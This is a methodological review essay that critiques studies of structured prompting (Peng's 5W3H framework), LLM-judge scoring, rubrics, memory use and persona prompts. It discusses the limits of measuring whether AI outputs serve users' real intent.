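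A better test of whether a value is private would be how much uncertainty remains after the model has read the prompt. That is at most 0.08 bits for the Tokyo sights and 3 bits for the publisher's country. The important question is which values leave this much uncertainty, and answering it requires measurements of real requests. Even for those values, the loss is irreversible only within a single exchange, because the publisher can read the report and reply "I meant India".

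### Would a stronger model close the gap?

Peng predicts that stronger models will improve more on public values than on private ones, and that the advantage of stating private values will not shrink. This is hard to test because whether a value counts as public or private depends on the model. If a stronger model starts to infer a value, that value becomes public for that model. Peng accepts that the boundary between public and private "migrates as models scale". The prediction can fail only if researchers classify the values before they test the stronger model, which Peng suggests doing in a future experiment on image generation.

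Stronger models seem to guess more of what people commonly want. In Yang and colleagues' study, o3-mini guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. But models that do better on complete requests don't always guess better. In Wen and colleagues' study, the agents that scored highest on complete questions generally lost the most points when details were missing, perhaps partly because their scores started higher.

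Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly for personal preferences in *JARVIS-Bench*. They asked 42 people 100 multiple-choice questions about their everyday preferences and had 54 models predict the answers. Without any information about the person, every model scored between 32.5% and 36.6%, while random guessing would score 25%. GPT-6 Astra scored 35.0%, hardly better than the 32.5% of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Some answers are evidently common enough to guess, but more capable models were barely better at predicting the rest. This supports Peng's prediction, although the questions are about people's habits rather than what they want from a particular document.

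### Memory, files and earlier conversation

Peng's theorem excludes anything a model knows about the user from outside the prompt. Many assistants now have some of this information, and it can let them infer a private value. When Zhang and colleagues supplied a log of each person's activities over 28 to 44 days, the average score rose from 34.8% to 47.2%. When the models also had a personal profile and a vague summary of the person's survey answers, GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2% and gpt-oss-20b 51.0%. The gap between them grew from 2.5 points to 22. Stronger models can therefore help a great deal with private values if they have evidence to work from.

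These averages may overstate how much a model can learn from a person's real log entries. About half the entries were synthetic, and the model that wrote them used a summary of the person's survey answers to plant clues. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's improvement came from those clues. It scored 34.7% with no log, 38.1% with just the real entries and 49.1% with the full log.

A model may not use the information it has. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, put preferences into simulated chat histories and tested whether systems could recall and act on them. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% of the preferences that users had stated outright, but only 56.1% of those mentioned in passing. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two thirds of the preferences they could recall. For example, a system might correctly answer that the user has a pollen allergy and then ignore the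 allergy when planning a spring picnic.

Models also often miss requirements found in project files and earlier decisions. In *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave models 75 tasks from real research projects, plus the project's files and a summary of earlier requests that still applied. Three models passed about 69% of tasks when the checks covered only the specified deliverables and general good practice. When the checks also covered requirements from the project's history and files, the same three passed between 28.4% and 40.0%. Some of this fall is automatic, because a task must pass every check and the fuller version has more of them. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the seven models tested, passed 66.2% on the full set. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) also tested unstated requirements that a model could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best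 of their 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

A conversation can reveal a value that the user refuses to state. Narasimhan and Narasimhan (2026), in *τ-Rec-Books*, had four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, recommend books to simulated users. The models succeeded 97.5% of the time when users stated every requirement at the start, but only 28.3% of the time when users never stated some of them. Models could still learn about the unstated requirements by proposing books and seeing which ones the user rejected. A simple program that used each rejection to eliminate possibilities solved 129 of the 135 tasks that had an answer. The program had the advantage of knowing the simulated user's rules, such as that a user who declined to discuss a topic had a requirement about it. Its success still shows that the conversation contained enough information to recover most of the hidden values.

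Remembered information can also make the output worse. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found that using memories of the user did not consistently improve responses, and that users sometimes strongly preferred responses written without them. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that stored preferences can lead models to leave out information that a decision depends on. For a Gemini model, a long memory alone raised the rate of such omissions from 16% to 40%. If someone at the publisher had once asked for brief answers, the assistant might apply that preference to the market analysis and leave out a risk the directors needed to know about.

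## Measuring whether an output serves the user's goal

If the publisher is available, a researcher can ask them whether a market analysis served its purpose. Most of Peng's experiments had no real user to ask. Peng wrote the tasks, models produced the outputs, and an *LLM judge* (a language model that rates language models' outputs) estimated how well each output would serve an imagined user.

### The goal alignment rubric

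In Peng's first study, the judge chose a whole number from these five:

| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 5 | The audience, purpose, depth and format all match, and the user needs no further prompts |
| 4 | The output achieves the main goals, with minor gaps in depth or detail |
| 3 | The output completes the task but in the wrong direction, such as a literary essay for someone who needed a decision framework |
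| 2 | The output is generic, and the user needs at least three more prompts |
| 1 | The output is irrelevant or misses the purpose completely |

The judge, DeepSeek-V3, received the prompt and the output. It was instructed to infer the most likely intent if the prompt was a plain request, and to check the output against the values in the prompt if it was structured. Peng describes the same two tests in the second study. The first study was blind in that the judge saw no condition labels, but an eight-part brief is easy to distinguish from a single sentence.

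In one case from the first study, a plain request about a "strategic penalty decision" produced a literary essay on law and morality, which scored 2. The structured version named compliance officers as the audience and produced a practical guide, which scored 5. Peng writes that the user wanted a decision framework, but the study had no separate record of what the user wanted, so the structured prompt was effectively both the treatment being tested and the standard for judging the outputs.

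Suppose an expansion tool fills in the publisher's audience as "investors". A report for investors matches the prompt and can score 5, although the publisher can't use it. With the five-word request, the judge may instead fill the gaps with the same defaults as the model that wrote the report. If both default to a general overview, the overview can score 5 even if the user wanted something else.

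The two tests can also favour either structured or plain prompts. A detailed specification gives the judge more to recognise in a good output, but also more small omissions to penalise. Peng's explanation is that structured prompts scored worse than plain ones on travel tasks because the judge penalised such omissions.

In the third study, according to its description of the method, the judge received only the original short task and the first 8,000 characters of each output. This tests every prompt the same way, but the judge lacks the details that the longer prompts specified. For example, a report on India and a report on the whole world are both plausible answers to "analyse the online education market", and the judge has no basis for determining which one the publisher wanted.

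| What the judge compares the output with | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The likely intent behind a plain prompt | An output that few people making the request would want | Unusual wishes that the prompt leaves out |
| The values in a structured prompt | A stated value that the output ignores | A stated value that is wrong, or a wish that has no field |
| The original short task, whatever prompt the model received | An output that few people making the request would want | Unusual wishes, including those stated in the longer prompt |
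| A separate record of the user's intent | Wishes that the output ignores and values that the prompt got wrong | Wishes that the user did not record |

However, Peng writes in the third study's limitations that the study evaluated structured outputs against their richer specifications. This conflicts with the description of the method, so it's unclear which test the judge applied.

The 8,000-character limit is also a problem because it amounts to roughly 1,300 words of English, while the tasks typically called for 500 to 3,000. If the publisher's 1,500-word report ended with its recommendation, that recommendation might not reach the judge. Chinese conveys much more in the same number of characters, so the limit would affect English outputs more.

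DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a third of the outputs it judged in the first study. It gave its own outputs an average of at least 4.9 for every type of prompt, while neither of the other two models averaged above 4.5 for any type. Peng attributes this to self-preference, although the scores alone can't rule out that DeepSeek's outputs were better. The third study avoided the problem by testing only other companies' models.

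Peng also reports that outputs with higher goal alignment needed fewer follow-up prompts (correlation −0.67) and takes this as evidence that both measures are valid. But the rubric partly defines scores of 5 and 2 by how many more prompts the user needs, so some of the correlation comes from the rubric's definitions.

### Full marks for following no instructions

The judge in the first study also rated five conventional qualities, including how well the output followed the prompt's constraints. All 180 outputs from plain prompts scored 5.000 for this, because the prompts contained no constraints to break. Outputs from structured prompts written in ordinary language averaged 4.467. Peng calls this *constraint scoring asymmetry*. A 1,700-word version of the publisher's report would lose marks only if the prompt set a limit, such as 1,500 words, even though it is too long for the directors with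 or without one.

Plain prompts also had the higher average across the five qualities, 4.838 against 4.527, a lead Peng calls spurious. Excluding the constraint scores gives averages of 4.797 and 4.542, which still leaves about four fifths of the gap. Peng suggests that the judge may prefer shorter, more polished outputs. The rating for completing the task could also favor plain prompts, since a five-word request leaves less to complete.

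Quality scores can also make plain prompts look more consistent than they are. In Peng's second study, the three models' average quality scores for the same plain Chinese prompt were close together, with a standard deviation of 0.160, while their goal alignment scores had a standard deviation of 0.655. The models all seemed to write good documents, but some documents suited the user's goal better than others. The pattern did not hold in English, where even the quality scores varied widely between models.

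A fairer comparison would check every output against the same list of requirements, whether or not its prompt stated them.

### Scoring structure and fidelity separately

*Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026) comes close to measuring whether an output serves the user's goal. Each of 30 tasks had a complete 5W3H prompt and seven shorter versions, each missing one dimension other than the task itself. Six models answered in Chinese, and three of them also answered in English and Japanese, which produced 2,880 outputs. DeepSeek-V3 gave each dimension a **structural score** and a **fidelity score** of 0, 0.5 or 1. As in Intent Signal Theory, the first measures whether the dimension has some value, and the second whether it has the right one. The right value is the one in the complete prompt, even if the model never received it. The overall fidelity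 score is again a weighted average.

If the publisher's prompt omits the audience and the model writes for investors, the audience dimension scores 1 for structure and 0 for fidelity. If all eight dimensions have equal weight and the other seven are correct, the overall fidelity would still be 0.875. Peng counts a score below 0.8 as a deficit, so an output with a deficit is usually wrong on several dimensions or on one with a large weight.

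Of the Chinese outputs, 25.7% scored 5 for goal alignment but below 0.8 for fidelity, as did 58.6% of the 634 English outputs with both scores. The goal alignment scores could reflect little of the variation in fidelity, since 84.7% of the Chinese outputs received the maximum. About 30% of those had low fidelity. One was a business report that lacked the two methods of strategic analysis named in the complete prompt, and another was a technical document with no sign of its intended audience.

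The judge scored goal alignment first, and Peng gave it further information in stages, apparently to keep the full specification from influencing that score. A judge that hasn't been told the publisher wanted a report on India has no basis for marking down one on the world market. The gap between the two scores therefore shows what the judge misses without the specification, but it doesn't show that the judge would miss the same faults with it.

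The fidelity score also depends on the complete prompt being right. Peng's example, a prompt for a guide to New York, came from the PPS platform. The prompt's audience includes first-time and returning tourists, solo travellers, couples, families with older children and small groups of friends. An output can match this description without suiting any particular traveller.

Another result is hard to reconcile with Peng's account, in which models fill in a missing dimension with generic content. If they do, removing a dimension should often lower fidelity but leave structure intact. Yet structure fell as predicted in 78–89% of comparisons, depending on the language, while fidelity did so in only 0–22%. These figures seem to show the opposite of Peng's interpretation, which is that structure recovers and fidelity does not.

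### The human check

Peng had two research collaborators rate 60 of the outputs without knowing the prompt condition or the judge's scores:

| Outputs | Number | Judge's average goal alignment | Raters' average goal alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gave 5, with fidelity below 0.8 | 25 | 5.00 | 3.12 |
| Judge gave 5, with fidelity of at least 0.9 | 15 | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| From complete prompts | 10 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
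| Judge gave 3 or less | 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The raters gave an average of 3.12 to the low-fidelity outputs the judge had scored 5, which supports the idea that an output with a perfect score can have serious faults. However, the raters were also stricter than the judge about high-fidelity outputs, which they gave an average of 3.90. The 0.78-point difference between these averages is a better estimate of how much low fidelity lowers the raters' scores than the full 1.88-point gap between the judge and the raters. The raters also barely distinguished the low-fidelity outputs the judge had scored 5 from those it had scored 3.

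Human and model scores had a rank correlation of 0.695 for fidelity and 0.251 for goal alignment, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The averages imply that the model gave 49 of the 60 outputs the top score of 5 for goal alignment. Its scores therefore barely rank the outputs, which explains part of the difference between the two correlations.

Two sets of scores can correlate highly and still differ in level. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared model and human scores for essays marked out of 1,000 and found judges that averaged anywhere from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below, a difference their correlations did not reveal. In Peng's sample, the raters' fidelity scores were 0.10 to 0.14 lower than the judge's in every group. The raters gave even the group with the highest fidelity an average of only 0.759, so the share of outputs below 0.8 depends heavily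 on who does the scoring.

The raters barely agreed with each other about goal alignment. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two raters' agreement score was 0.006, almost exactly chance. Their fidelity scores had a correlation of 0.478, which looks much better but doesn't measure exact agreement. If one rater always scored a point lower than the other, their scores would never match but would have a perfect rank correlation.

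Still, the two raters applied different standards. The rater who already knew 5W3H gave an average of 4.20 to outputs from complete prompts and 2.40 to outputs the judge had scored 3. The rater who was new to 5W3H gave both groups an average of 3.60. With only ten outputs in each group, this difference could be chance, but familiarity with the framework may also have affected what the raters considered a good answer.

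People often struggle to judge on someone else's behalf. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators guessed which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying. The two annotators in a pair agreed 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.189. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), post writers labeled their own emotions, and outside readers' labels agreed with theirs at kappas of only 0 to 0.45.

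### Giving evaluators the missing context

Evaluators may disagree because each imagines a different user. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when evaluators all have the same user in mind. They started with 3,580 queries from five datasets and kept the 1,881 that three models classified as underspecified. Models then wrote about nine follow-up questions per query, each with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a question might be whether the user has high blood pressure. The researchers used one consistent set of answers as the context for each query.

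The researchers compared three pairs of models in three settings: nobody had the context, only the evaluators had it, or both the models and the evaluators had it. Three people judged each of 100 examples for every pair and setting, which gave 2,700 ratings. Five model judges also evaluated each pair.

Context raised agreement among the human evaluators by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points, though only the largest increase was statistically significant. For model judges, the increases were 2.7 to 10.9 points, all significant. Explanations based on surface qualities such as style also became 5 to 7 points less common. Context could even change which model won, as in the comparison of GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash:

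| Who had the context | Human verdicts: GPT-4o / Gemini | Model verdicts: GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Evaluators only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Models and evaluators | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

The middle row is the best test of the evaluators, because the models wrote their answers without context in both of the first two settings. The model judges reversed their verdict between those settings, while human verdicts hardly changed. In the other two pairs as well, giving context only to the evaluators changed the model judges' favourite, once from a virtual tie, but never the human favourite. The human verdict reversed in the last row only after the models had the context too, so the reversal may reflect better answers from GPT-4o more than a change in how people judge.

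People who had the context checked each response against every follow-up answer before choosing a winner, so some of the improvement in agreement may come from working through a checklist. Agreement also doesn't show that the evaluators chose the better response for a real user, because models generated the contexts. Other people who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

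Malaviya and colleagues also had a Gemini model rate how relevant GPT-4o's default answers were to different kinds of users. The answers seemed to suit people from Western cultures and people with higher incomes best, though human ratings only partly agreed. If this is right, a judge that infers the "most likely" user could give high scores to outputs that consistently serve other users less well.

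### Rubrics and real users

A rubric can turn a user's context into specific checks. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) contrasts a general instruction to include the relevant clinical facts with a check that the answer gives the acetaminophen dose for a user who weighs 50 kg.

For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no checks for each of 1,147 pairs of responses. The experts worked from the request alone, so they couldn't tailor the checks to a response they liked. Judges picked the better response about 27 percentage points more often with these rubrics than with model-written ones. Poor rubrics can also make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which naive model-written rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy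 from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

An expert who reads only the request can work out that a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks, but not that the publisher means India. When a value can't be inferred from the request, the rubric has to come from the user.

Giving an LLM judge background information about the user doesn't reliably enable it to predict what the user will like. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), real users said which parts of a personalised research tool's output they liked. Four LLM judges had the same background material as the users and six worked examples, but they predicted satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common answer.

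LLM judges also tend to rate outputs too highly. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that every judge rated personalised responses higher than people did. People considered 54.6% of those responses no better than generic ones, and the best judge's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.37. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of 47 listeners, 17% of the recommended episodes were a good fit according to the judge but not the listeners.

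### Designing a sounder measure

Peng recommends that researchers in future studies write a *gold-intent document*, an independent record of what the user wants, before constructing any prompts. In the publisher's case, the researcher would record that the directors must decide whether to launch in India, and would mark the recommendation as essential, the table as desirable and the choice of competitors as open. The researcher would then turn the essential items into checks before any model wrote a report, and apply the same checks to every report.

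Some newer benchmarks define the user's intent before the model responds. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a simulated user has hidden wishes and reveals each one only when the model asks about it. *ProactBench* (2026) has a model write each rubric before the response exists and hides it from the model being tested. These methods avoid using the prompt itself as the grading standard, but simulated users can't show whether a real person would be satisfied.

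With real people, recording their intent can change the result. A publisher who has to describe the audience and purpose in detail before writing a "plain" request will probably write a better request than usual. It would be safer to collect the plain request first, then record the intent before the publisher sees any output. The publisher may still change their mind after reading a report, so the study should also ask for a final verdict and keep it separate from the original checks.

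The publisher is the best person to give that verdict, but shouldn't know which prompt produced which report. In Peng's user study, 50 people rated outputs for their own tasks, and the averages, between 3.16 and 4.04, left plenty of room for higher ratings. But they knew when they were using 5W3H, and always tried the plain request first. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance, so knowing which method they were using could have affected the ratings considerably. If the publisher isn't available, at least two raters should judge the reports against the intent record without seeing the prompts, and the study should state how often they agree.

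A longer scale won't necessarily remove the ceiling. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that LLM judges often give tied ratings when they see one response at a time, because most responses look strong in isolation. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges scored mathematical solutions from 1 to 10. GPT-OSS models used much of the range, while Qwen models mostly gave scores near 10.

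Direct comparisons can show a difference between two reports that would both score 5. The publisher could read them in random order and say which would be more useful to the directors, or that neither is better. A small trial beforehand would show whether the checks are demanding enough. If most reports pass all of them, the researcher needs harder tasks before comparing prompts.

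## What task, purpose, audience and context each contribute

Removing one dimension from a complete prompt should show what that dimension contributes. In the ablation study that produced the fidelity scores above, Peng did this for ten tasks each in travel planning, business analysis and technical documentation. Peng deleted each field in turn, except "what", which identifies the task, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Of the 2,880 outputs, 2,520 came from prompts with a field missing.

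### Deleting one field at a time

Peng counts a missing value as public, meaning that the model could fill it in suitably, if the whole output still has a fidelity score of at least 0.7. The share of public cases was 31.5% overall but varied widely by field and type of task:

| Cases | Share public |
|---|---|
| "How to do" missing (the highest of the seven fields) | 55.0% |
| "Who" missing (the lowest) | 15.6% |
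| Travel tasks | 51.4% |
| Business tasks | 22.7% |
| Technical tasks | 20.5% |

The order is plausible. Most visitors to New York want similar things, while a business analysis depends on the particular business. A model may also be able to do a task sensibly without information about who will read the result.

However, the test doesn't check the missing value itself. Because fidelity is a weighted average over all eight dimensions, the report wrongly written for investors in the earlier example still scored 0.875. Its audience would count as public even though the model guessed wrong. Peng also chose the weights, which differ by type of task. An error in a heavily weighted field lowers the score more, so "who" could have the lowest rate partly because of its weight.

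Peng's comparison of languages is also inconsistent. Peng writes that English outputs had higher public rates than Chinese ones, with Japanese in between. But the three models' English rates, 22.4% to 27.1%, are all below the overall rate of 31.5%, which would be impossible if English were the highest.

As a separate check, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 labeled whether the missing values were predictable from each task's title and type. Their labels hardly matched the public rates (rank correlation 0.157). In travel tasks, 85% of the cases with "where" missing were public, but the models labeled only 10% of those values predictable. Peng attributes this gap to almost any sensible default earning some credit there. The models labeled none of the "who" and "how much" values predictable. This is better evidence than the public rates that those fields are worth filling in, but it is still two models'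 judgment and doesn't measure an effect on any output.

Peng predicted that deleting a field would lower fidelity. The data supported this in 17% of comparisons in Chinese, 22% in Japanese and none in English. Fidelity fell by an average of 0.061 in private cases and rose by 0.118 in public ones. Private cases were about twice as common, so over all 2,520 cases, deleting a field lowered fidelity by about 0.005. If the eight dimensions had equal weights, getting one of them completely wrong would lower fidelity by 0.125.

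The rise in public cases, which Peng calls super-recovery, could be largely due to chance, because Peng sorted the cases by their scores after the deletion. Suppose deleting a field has no effect and the score varies between 0.65 and 0.75 from one output to the next. If the complete prompt scores 0.65 and the shortened prompt scores 0.75, the case counts as public and shows a gain of 0.10. If the scores are reversed, it counts as private and shows a loss of 0.10.

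The missing information may still have mattered, because a field can look useless when other fields repeat its content, as in the example with 64 interpretations. In the New York prompt, "what" specifies a five-day guide, "how to do" specifies five daily themes and "how much" specifies a five-day itinerary, so deleting any one of them leaves the length of the trip in the other two. The analysis also seems to rest on only about 20 groups of outputs, so it could easily have missed real effects.

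The study therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that each dimension matters. The judge scored every dimension separately, so the same data allow a better test, which is comparing the audience score with and without the audience field and doing the same for the other six dimensions.

Users apparently don't need to tell the model which dimensions matter most. In a further experiment with ten tasks and three models, Peng's prompts stated how much weight each dimension should get. Fidelity averaged 0.971 with weights chosen to suit the type of task and 0.994 with equal weights. Fidelity dropped to 0.750 when Peng swapped the highest and lowest weights, mostly because of the technical tasks.

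### The task

Since Peng never removed the task, the best evidence about it comes from AI agents. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted information from the instructions in three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro asks for repairs to real code. The researchers, from the AI data company Scale AI, based their categories on observed failures. They studied 33 office tasks to see what kinds of missing information made agents fail or reach different results, and settled on four:

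| Category | What it covers | Nearest 5W3H dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce and what counts as success | What |
| Constraint | Thresholds, periods, selection rules, methods | When, how much, how to do |
| Input | Which file, database or tool to use | None |
| Context | Jargon, business rules, conventions, recipients | Part of who |

None of the four covers why the user wants the task done. This omission may be due more to the limits of the benchmarks than to purpose being unimportant, because their checks can confirm that a payroll file has the right columns but not that it helped anyone.

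A Gemini model picked out pieces of each instruction and rated how critical and how guessable each one was. Pu and colleagues favoured pieces that seemed critical and hard to guess, deleted one or two at a time, and ran agents several times on each shortened version. They then sorted the versions by what happened:

- **Outcome-critical:** every attempt failed.
- **Divergent:** at least one attempt succeeded, but the attempts ended in different states.
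- **Benign:** every attempt reached the same successful result.

They discarded deletions that only turned the request into a different task. For example, removing the age range from a request to find users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request to find all users.

On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every original task in at least one of three attempts, but only 60.5% of tasks with one piece missing and 38.7% with two. GPT-5.2 also completed every original task, then 44.7% and 40.3% of the shortened versions. These drops are larger than a typical omission would cause, because the researchers kept only tasks that both models had already completed and deliberately made half of the shortened versions outcome-critical. The one-piece and two-piece figures also come from different tasks (38 and 62 of them, judging by the percentages), so comparing them doesn't show how removing a second piece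 affects the same task.

The results by category depend on the kind of work:

| Missing | MCP-Atlas: Opus 4.5 | MCP-Atlas: GPT-5.2 | SWE-Bench Pro: Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Bench Pro: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Goal | 42.3% | 48.1% | 64.3% | 61.4% |
| Constraint | 36.7% | 32.7% | 82.0% | 66.0% |
| Input | 40.8% | 34.7% | 91.3% | 78.3% |
| Context | 91.7% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 83.3% |

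In code repair, a missing goal was the most harmful omission for all four models. An agent can search the code for the right file, but it may not be able to tell from the code what the user wants changed. On MCP-Atlas, missing constraints and inputs were about as harmful as missing goals. Missing context was the least harmful there for all five models, but the percentages imply only 12 deletions of context, so one task changes the figure by eight points. Some versions lacked pieces from two categories and count towards both.

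In the office tasks, 146 of 233 deletions were outcome-critical. The missing information doesn't explain every failure, because the five models completed only 54% to 69% of these tasks even with full instructions.

Replacing a detail with vague words did more harm than deleting it. On the same office tasks, a Gemini model succeeded on 29.6% of the versions with the detail deleted and 19.2% of those with a vague substitute, such as "a specific shade of blue" for an exact colour code. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague references lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas missing details are easier to notice. If that holds for prompt frameworks, a user with no particular length in mind would do better to leave "how much" blank than to write "a suitable length".

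### Purpose

A good model can infer from "the company must decide whether to launch a service" that the report needs a recommendation, that the cost of entering the market matters, and that the history of online education probably doesn't. These inferences make the statement useful, since taken literally it rules out few reports.

Frameworks rarely separate purpose from the other dimensions well enough to test what it contributes. In Peng's second study, the example "why" field was to help first-time visitors to Japan and exclude closed venues. This combines a purpose, an audience and a requirement, so deleting the field removes all three. The later ablation study includes a business report written without the "why" field. The judge gave it full marks for goal alignment, although it lacked the strategic rationale and its fidelity was only 0.6.

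Professional translators have long worked from a *brief*, which states the purpose, readers and style of a translation. *Prompting ChatGPT for Translation* (2024) compared using such a brief with giving ChatGPT a basic command or the role of translator or author. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, Kayano and Sugawara (2025) had ChatGPT translate the corporate philosophy of 33 Japanese companies, both with a basic prompt and with a specification that included the aim of appealing to global investors. Eighteen English speakers, most with degrees in fields such as finance, ranked the translations without knowing how each one was made. They preferred the translations made with the specification, but the effect was small (0.127, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium). One of two language experts found fewer errors in those translations, while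 the other gave both sets almost the same error score (1.29 and 1.28).

Kayano and Sugawara's specification also covered the source text, the audience and the tone, so the purpose may not explain the result. The readers received the specification too, which helped them favor translations that followed it.

*Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers a user's motivations from how they work. Users rated its proposed actions 0.78 points higher than a comparison system's for addressing their underlying needs, with no difference in immediate usefulness. When one user was drafting a literature review, the system proposed questions to test his understanding instead of a critique of the draft, and he rated this highly. Either response would fit a request for help with the draft, so choosing between them depends on knowing the user's motive. But the system inferred that motive from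 the user's activity, so the result doesn't show what a user gains by stating it.

None of these experiments is a direct test, which would add the publisher's reason to an otherwise fixed prompt and check whether the report became more useful for the decision.

### The reader and the role

The prompt "Write for cardiologists" specifies who will read the output, while "You are a cardiologist" specifies whom the model should imitate. The two instructions can lead to opposite kinds of writing, since a cardiologist may be writing for a frightened patient.

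5W3H combines the audience and the author in one field, "who", which Peng's first study defines as audience, author role and expertise level. The second study's example is a travel blogger writing for urban professionals aged 25 to 35. In the New York prompt from the ablation study, the field is labeled "Role" but lists the tourists who will use the guide. The low public rate for "who" therefore doesn't show whether models are worse at inferring the reader or the author.

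Researchers have tested roles, or *personas*, mostly on questions with a known answer. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 27 sets of questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics. Telling a model that it was an expert helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the sets, depending on the model and the kind of expert. More specialised experts helped slightly, by 0.8 percentage points for each step, such as from history to ancient history or from ancient history to Minoan civilisation. Giving the model irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, cut accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case.

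Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that even relevant expert personas reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. The researchers suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. A multiple-choice question leaves no choice of reader or style open, so a persona has no missing intent to supply.

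In open-ended tasks, a role can stand in for unstated wishes about depth and style. Hu and colleagues found that long personas raised scores by 0.65 points out of 10 for extracting information and by 0.60 for science questions, but lowered coding scores by 0.65. In their example of a better email, the version with a writing persona adds a subject line and asks for feedback on three named points, changes the user could have requested directly.

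Averages can hide such changes. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with and without expert roles, and a Claude model scored the answers from 1 to 5:

| Prompt | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.390 |
| General expert | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.373 |
| Expert chosen to suit the question | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.382 |

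The researchers designed the roles to encourage professional terminology, so some loss of clarity is unsurprising. Answers from the chosen experts scored slightly higher than answers with no role on requests for advice (4.403 against 4.376) and lower on requests for an explanation (4.319 against 4.435). The questions generally didn't state how much the reader already knew, so the judge usually couldn't assess whether the extra depth was an improvement for that reader.

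Some of the benefit of giving a model a role may have nothing to do with expertise. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared prompts that differed only in whether they called the model "world-class" or "skilled". The "world-class" version won 61.2% of comparisons overall and 74.4% for essays, but only 54.4% for translation. Both versions named the same profession, so the stronger adjective seems to act as a request for better work. The same study found that directly asking the model to make more effort also improved quality.

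The three persona studies with named experts used models from early 2025 or before, and newer models may respond differently. The studies also don't examine audience. *ELI-Why* (2025) tests one aspect of audience, the reader's level of schooling, by having models explain the same thing for several levels and once with no level stated. GPT-4 often gave its elementary-school explanations an everyday setting, such as playing in the park. The stated audience clearly affected the writing, but an everyday setting helps the reader only if it makes the explanation easier to follow.

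### Context and tone

Pu and colleagues use "context" mainly to mean the specialist knowledge needed to interpret an instruction, but in translation it often means the situation in which someone speaks. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) tested what describing that situation contributes, separately from instructions about tone. They had Gemma 3 27B translate 504 English sentences into each of five languages. The description might be that two female friends are talking, and the tone instruction might be to use casual language. The researchers call the tone instructions "purpose", although these instructions don't include a reason for the translation or the tone.

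A Gemini model then rated from 0 to 100 how well each translation suited the full instruction:

| Language | No instruction | Situation only | Tone only | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 89.0 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| Indonesian | 83.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Ukrainian | 90.7 | 95.4 | 94.5 | 96.9 |
| Khmer | 72.3 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Javanese | 77.2 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 84.4 |

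In Indonesian, describing the situation alone added 13.1 points and specifying the tone alone added 12.5, but the full instruction added only 15.2. The two overlap because a model told that two friends are chatting can infer a casual tone. In Khmer, situation and tone added 3.6 and 4.0 points separately and 7.9 together, so they hardly overlapped. Merx and colleagues suggest that the model is worse at judging which tone suits a situation in languages for which it has less training text. How much one dimension reveals about another therefore depends on the model as well as the request. A strong model might infer the publisher's preferred tone from the mention of company directors, while a weaker one would need the tone field.

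The benefit also depended on the kind of text. With the same model, full instructions added 16.5 points for conversations, 14.8 for social media comments and only 2.5 for how-to texts. In a second set of translations into French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, they made almost no difference to news. This is probably because the model defaults to the tone of ordinary written prose, which suits news but not a chat between friends, so the instructions add more useful information for the chat.

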